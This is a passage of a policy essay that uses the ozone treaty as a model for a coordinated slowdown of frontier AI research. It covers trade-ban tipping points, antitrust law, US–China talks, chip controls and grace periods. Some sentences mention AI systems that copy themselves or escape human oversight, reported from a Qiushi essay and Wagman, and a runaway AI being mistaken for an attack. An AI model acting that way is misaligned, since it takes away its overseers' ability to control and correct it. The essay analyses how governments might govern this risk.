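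A limit could also protect the company that is already ahead. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the blogger manton (2026) responded to Anthropic's June call for an option to pause by saying it was "pretty convenient" to have competitors stop while billions of dollars in revenue kept coming in. The concern is plausible for a halt that binds everyone, since the companies would stay in roughly the same order. It is much less plausible for a waiting period that applies only at the frontier, because the leader would lose time to the companies behind it.

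CFC limits raised prices by reducing the supply of something people were buying. A cap on research compute would instead free chips for serving customers, which would increase the supply of AI and probably lower its price. Companies would more likely profit from a cap by spending less on research. If all the frontier companies slowed down together, each could cut that spending without falling behind and keep selling its existing products. A company that slowed down alone would save the same money but might lose its customers.

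People sometimes treat Anthropic's finances in late 2026 as a test of whether a company can afford restraint. Karpf notes that by September the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that its stock market debut on November 19 raised $81 billion. After the first day of trading, the Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion.

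Anthropic's shares had risen 11.4% to $102.32 by early afternoon in New York on November 30, the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the six-week delay, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026). The first-day valuation, at about $97 a share, implies about 18 billion shares, so a gain of about $10.50 a share added close to $190 billion to the company's market value.

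The rise can't show that investors expected to profit from slower research. They may have liked the same essay's call for a law that would bind Anthropic's rivals, or the improvements it described in the company's security. They may also have thought the delay too short to matter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, so the announcement may have helped its reputation.

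The reaction is an even poorer guide to a strict limit. Reuters attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends partly to pressure from investors, though fear of losing ground to rivals could explain it equally well. Profits from existing models would help Anthropic survive a long halt, but two profitable quarters cannot by themselves justify its $1.75 trillion valuation. Its shareholders are paying largely for future growth, and they probably expect much of that growth to come from better models. They have no equivalent of the more profitable product that DuPont's shareholders could expect to follow the ban.

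## Whether rival companies and countries would join

Frontier AI companies don't have a more profitable product to switch to, so they and their governments would need another reason to accept a limit. The ozone negotiators also had to give countries a reason to join, because a government that stayed out of the treaty could keep using cheap CFCs and still benefit from other countries' cuts. Yet the treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

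### Trade, time and money

The treaty's trade rules made it costly to stay out. *Article 4* of the 1987 text, published by the UN Environment Programme, required each party to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. The parties would then list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. They also promised to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and to stop subsidising such exports. A later amendment banned exports of the chemicals themselves to non-parties, starting in 1993.

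A country could avoid the ban without joining if the parties found that it was keeping to the schedule and reporting its data. Taiwan, which could not join, followed the schedule anyway.

Developing countries also got more time. UNEP's *Article 5* lets a developing country delay its cuts by ten years, as long as its use of the original chemicals stays below 0.3 kilograms per person.

This was not enough for China and India. They had more than a third of the world's people and, by 1989, sixteen CFC factories between them, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). Industrialised countries, with less than a quarter of the world's population, used 88% of the CFCs. China and India argued that the countries that had caused the problem should pay to solve it. Their bargaining position was strong because growth in China,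 India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled the world's 1986 CFC production even if all four had obeyed the treaty.

In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra costs of switching. Its budget grew from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26, the Multilateral Fund reports. Under UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*, about $429 million of the latest budget comes from earlier contributions and other sources rather than new money.

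By 2025, the fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has supported 10,584 projects in 144 countries, averaging roughly $424,000 each.

China joined the ozone treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger thinks the money and the promise of new technology mattered most to both. China also wanted its exporters to keep their foreign markets. India was more reluctant, because two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses and it feared depending on chemicals that only foreign companies could make. The threat of trade sanctions helped persuade it.

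### How a trade ban can tip countries into joining

The economist Scott Barrett considers the trade ban the treaty's main incentive to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* summarises his argument that each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until joining became the better choice for everyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ten identical countries trade in refrigerators and similar goods, and each country gains 1 unit from each partner it trades with. Joining the treaty costs a country 3 units, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. Under a trade ban, members and outsiders cannot trade with each other. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, because a country gets that benefit whether or not it joins.

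| Other countries in the treaty | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

A country always does better by staying out if there is no trade ban. The ban creates a tipping point at six members, and once a seventh joins, every remaining country wants to join too. Below six, the ban discourages joining, because a lone member would lose all its trading partners. Early members therefore need to know that others will join too. The ozone treaty dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it.

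A fund that paid the whole 3 units would lower the tipping point, so that a country would want to join once five others had joined, instead of seven.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested a similar game in a laboratory. When a single player could link trade to the common goal for the whole group, groups tried the link more often but also more often failed to coordinate. When the link required enough votes to pass the tipping point, fewer groups adopted it, but it worked better and players earned more overall.

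A threat also has to be credible. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the ozone treaty's threatened trade ban was credible because it would help the countries imposing it, by stopping CFC production from moving to non-members. They never had to carry out the threat. Barrett warns that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe.

### When staying out could bring a lasting lead

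A country that ignored the ozone treaty could gain cheaper refrigerants. One that kept racing while others slowed their AI research might gain a lead that the others could never make up. Suppose that each country that holds back adds something to the value of that lead. With the same trade ban and the same costs as before, the choice changes as follows:

| Other countries in the agreement | Join | Stay out, lead worth nothing | Stay out, lead worth 0.5 per member | Stay out, lead worth 1 per member |
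|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |

A moderately valuable lead raises the tipping point from six members to eight. If the lead is very valuable, there is no tipping point, because each new member adds as much to the benefit of staying out as the trade ban takes away.

The result depends on how governments judge the danger. Suppose the other nine have joined, and the last country believes that continuing to race carries a 30% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 20 units. Its expected gain from staying out falls from 9 to 3, so it does better by joining. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of power would therefore respond differently to the same offer than one that fears losing control of AI.

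The number of members is also a poor measure of how well an AI treaty would work. Damage to the ozone layer depended on the world's total emissions, so a few small holdouts did little harm. With AI, a single developer might cause a disaster. But only a few countries could plausibly host that developer, so getting the United States and China to join matters far more than getting other countries to join.

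### Agreements between companies

Congress can bind all American companies at once, so they don't need a tipping point. Until it does, companies that agree to slow down together risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay better models could look much like an agreement to limit output, which is one of the clearest violations.

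Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both remarks now appear in a lawsuit, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down, and rely on the companies' public statements. The suit alleges potential harm to paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Scripps News, 2026).

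Companies' public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of a pact between them, because each may have had its own reasons for wanting a slowdown. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their damages, so a company's lawyers might advise against a pact even if they expected to win in court.

A concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence under US antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is unsafe. A pact between companies to slow AI would rest on much the same argument.

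Companies have more freedom to share test methods or warn each other about attacks, because doing so need not limit what anyone sells. Similarly, CFC producers shared the cost of testing whether substitutes were toxic, while governments set the limits on CFCs.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect the companies' own position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest a structure for safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors whether existing law can already recognise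 genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

Suspicion of a broad antitrust exemption is reasonable, because it might also protect deals that raise prices or keep out newcomers. The government has narrower tools. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements that give participating companies a defence against antitrust claims, as the government did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Justice Department can also state that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but consumers could still sue.

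A law requiring a waiting period would avoid most of this trouble, because companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with their rivals. Companies can also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. Competition law is therefore a good reason for companies to seek legislation, but it does not justify a company's refusal to slow down by itself.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

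On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington three days later. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

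*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it would not require anyone to slow down. The closest precedent in the ozone case is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose parties agreed to cooperate on research and accepted a general duty to protect the ozone layer, but set no cuts. The treaty that did set cuts followed 30 months later.

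Chinese institutions were more outspoken in November. According to ifeng, the country's economic planning agency said on November 3 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. An essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

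None of this commits China to a limit. Faster legislation need not mean slower research, and a country that is behind would benefit from an American slowdown whatever its leaders believed. But *Qiushi* is written largely for the Party's own officials, so the essay was probably not just a message to Americans. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Xi also said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

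### Chips, markets and models as leverage

America's control over advanced chips is the closest parallel to the ozone treaty's trade ban. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Stanciuc reports that chip controls were not part of the September talks.

The ozone treaty's trade ban and the US controls on chip exports have different purposes. A country could escape the ban by cutting its CFCs, but the United States would still deny China chips if it slowed its AI research. To use the controls as leverage, the United States would have to offer chips in return for slower research, yet those chips are what China would need to speed it up. The United States could limit sales to monitored data centres that serve customers, but the offer would then be less useful to China, which can also make its own chips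 or smuggle them in.

China can retaliate too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on their export, and within weeks China and the United States agreed to suspend several of their measures against each other. This fits Barrett and Dannenberg's model, in which a trade threat is more likely to fail when outsiders can retaliate.

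The United States could also close its market to AI products from countries that refuse a limit. This would hurt a company that sells its models abroad, but would do little to one that gives them away. It would have no effect on a model that a government uses in secret.

Denying other countries access to American models is weaker still, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. The best of these are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Axios reports that American companies and officials worry about the gap closing. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. Open models are further behind the models that companies keep for internal use.

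Open models also affect how long a domestic waiting period could be. Suppose the best open model is six months behind the frontier and a company has to wait nine months before using its own newest model for research. Its researchers could get better help by downloading a competitor's open model. The law would have to cover downloaded models as well, and it would not stop companies abroad from using them.

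### A grace period for countries that are behind

The ozone grace period did limited harm because Article 5 let annual CFC use grow to no more than 0.3 kilograms per person. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 weighted tonnes a year, roughly a third of the world's 1986 total. That would have been serious, but a country could not gain a lasting advantage by being the last to make CFCs.

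With AI, extra time to comply could let a country take the lead. Suppose China is nine months behind, and an agreement halves the speed of American research but leaves China free for 18 months. The Americans would make nine months' worth of progress in that time. If China kept moving at the old American pace, it would make 18 months' worth and draw level. People who fear a Chinese lead would reject these terms, and those who fear the technology itself might also object, because two countries would then be at the frontier instead of one.

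A grace period with a ceiling would be easier to accept. Countries that are behind could develop freely up to a fixed level of capability and then face the same limits as everyone else. The level would have to be fixed because a limit that applied only at "the frontier" would rise with the leader's progress. The ceiling would prevent countries that are catching up from reaching more dangerous capabilities, but the leader would still lose some or all of its advantage. The leader would also need proof that the others had stopped at the ceiling, which would require a reliable way to measure capability.

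Countries with no frontier company would give up little under a ceiling for now, and a share in the benefits may matter more to them than extra time. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty that would combine safety rules with wider access to AI and a fairer distribution of the income from it. A core group would adopt the safety rules first, but the rules should eventually apply to every country.

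Benefit sharing could win over countries that want to use AI, but it would probably not satisfy a country that hopes to lead. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund could calculate the cost of converting a factory. A chance at a lasting lead in AI is probably worth far more, and nobody can calculate how much. The fund's total payments through 2025 equal about 0.2% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

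Cass-Beggs and colleagues also suggest that only a joint international laboratory should develop very high-risk AI. This would give countries less reason to race, since they would share whatever the laboratory produced. But they would also have to share their best methods, which makes the laboratory one of the hardest parts of the plan to negotiate.

### Agreement without trust

Wagman thinks the United States and China could agree without trusting each other, because they need only a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe. Neither gains from an AI system that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone build a biological weapon. They could still disagree about censorship, surveillance and military use.

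Trade disputes show that rivals can enforce rules without much trust. Barrett gives the example of American tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to take effect less than a year before a US presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began. The threat worked because the Europeans could carry it out themselves.

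The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a much weaker penalty. A country that missed its target had to make extra cuts in the next period, but it could demand an easier target for that period before agreeing to take part.

Sceptics can reply that the damage from a steel tariff mostly ends when the tariff is lifted, while a secret lead in AI might be permanent. Wagman's argument is convincing for an agreement to report incidents, because a country loses little if the other side cheats. For a limit on research, the argument depends on inspections that neither government has yet accepted.

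### Whether to start at home

Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, as a signal to China, and negotiate afterwards. The opposing view is that the United States would be giving away something it could have traded. If China expected the pause to continue anyway, it would have less reason to offer anything in return.

Climate policy gives some evidence against waiting for others. In 1992, the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the plan. But acting alone did not work well either. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut their emissions by 20% by 2005, and Barrett reports that all four failed.

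The ozone record is more encouraging for a modest start at home, since the American spray-can ban gave producers a reason to want a treaty. A 60-day waiting period might do the same for AI companies, and it would probably preserve some of the American lead. American officials would also have a working rule to show their Chinese counterparts. A national halt of a year or more could use up the whole lead before the talks ended.

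Congress could adopt the 60-day wait immediately, along with a longer one that would take effect only if China adopts a comparable rule. This borrows from the ozone treaty, which took effect only once the countries that had joined accounted for enough of the world's consumption of the chemicals. It would also let China's government influence how long American companies have to wait, which Congress might refuse to accept.
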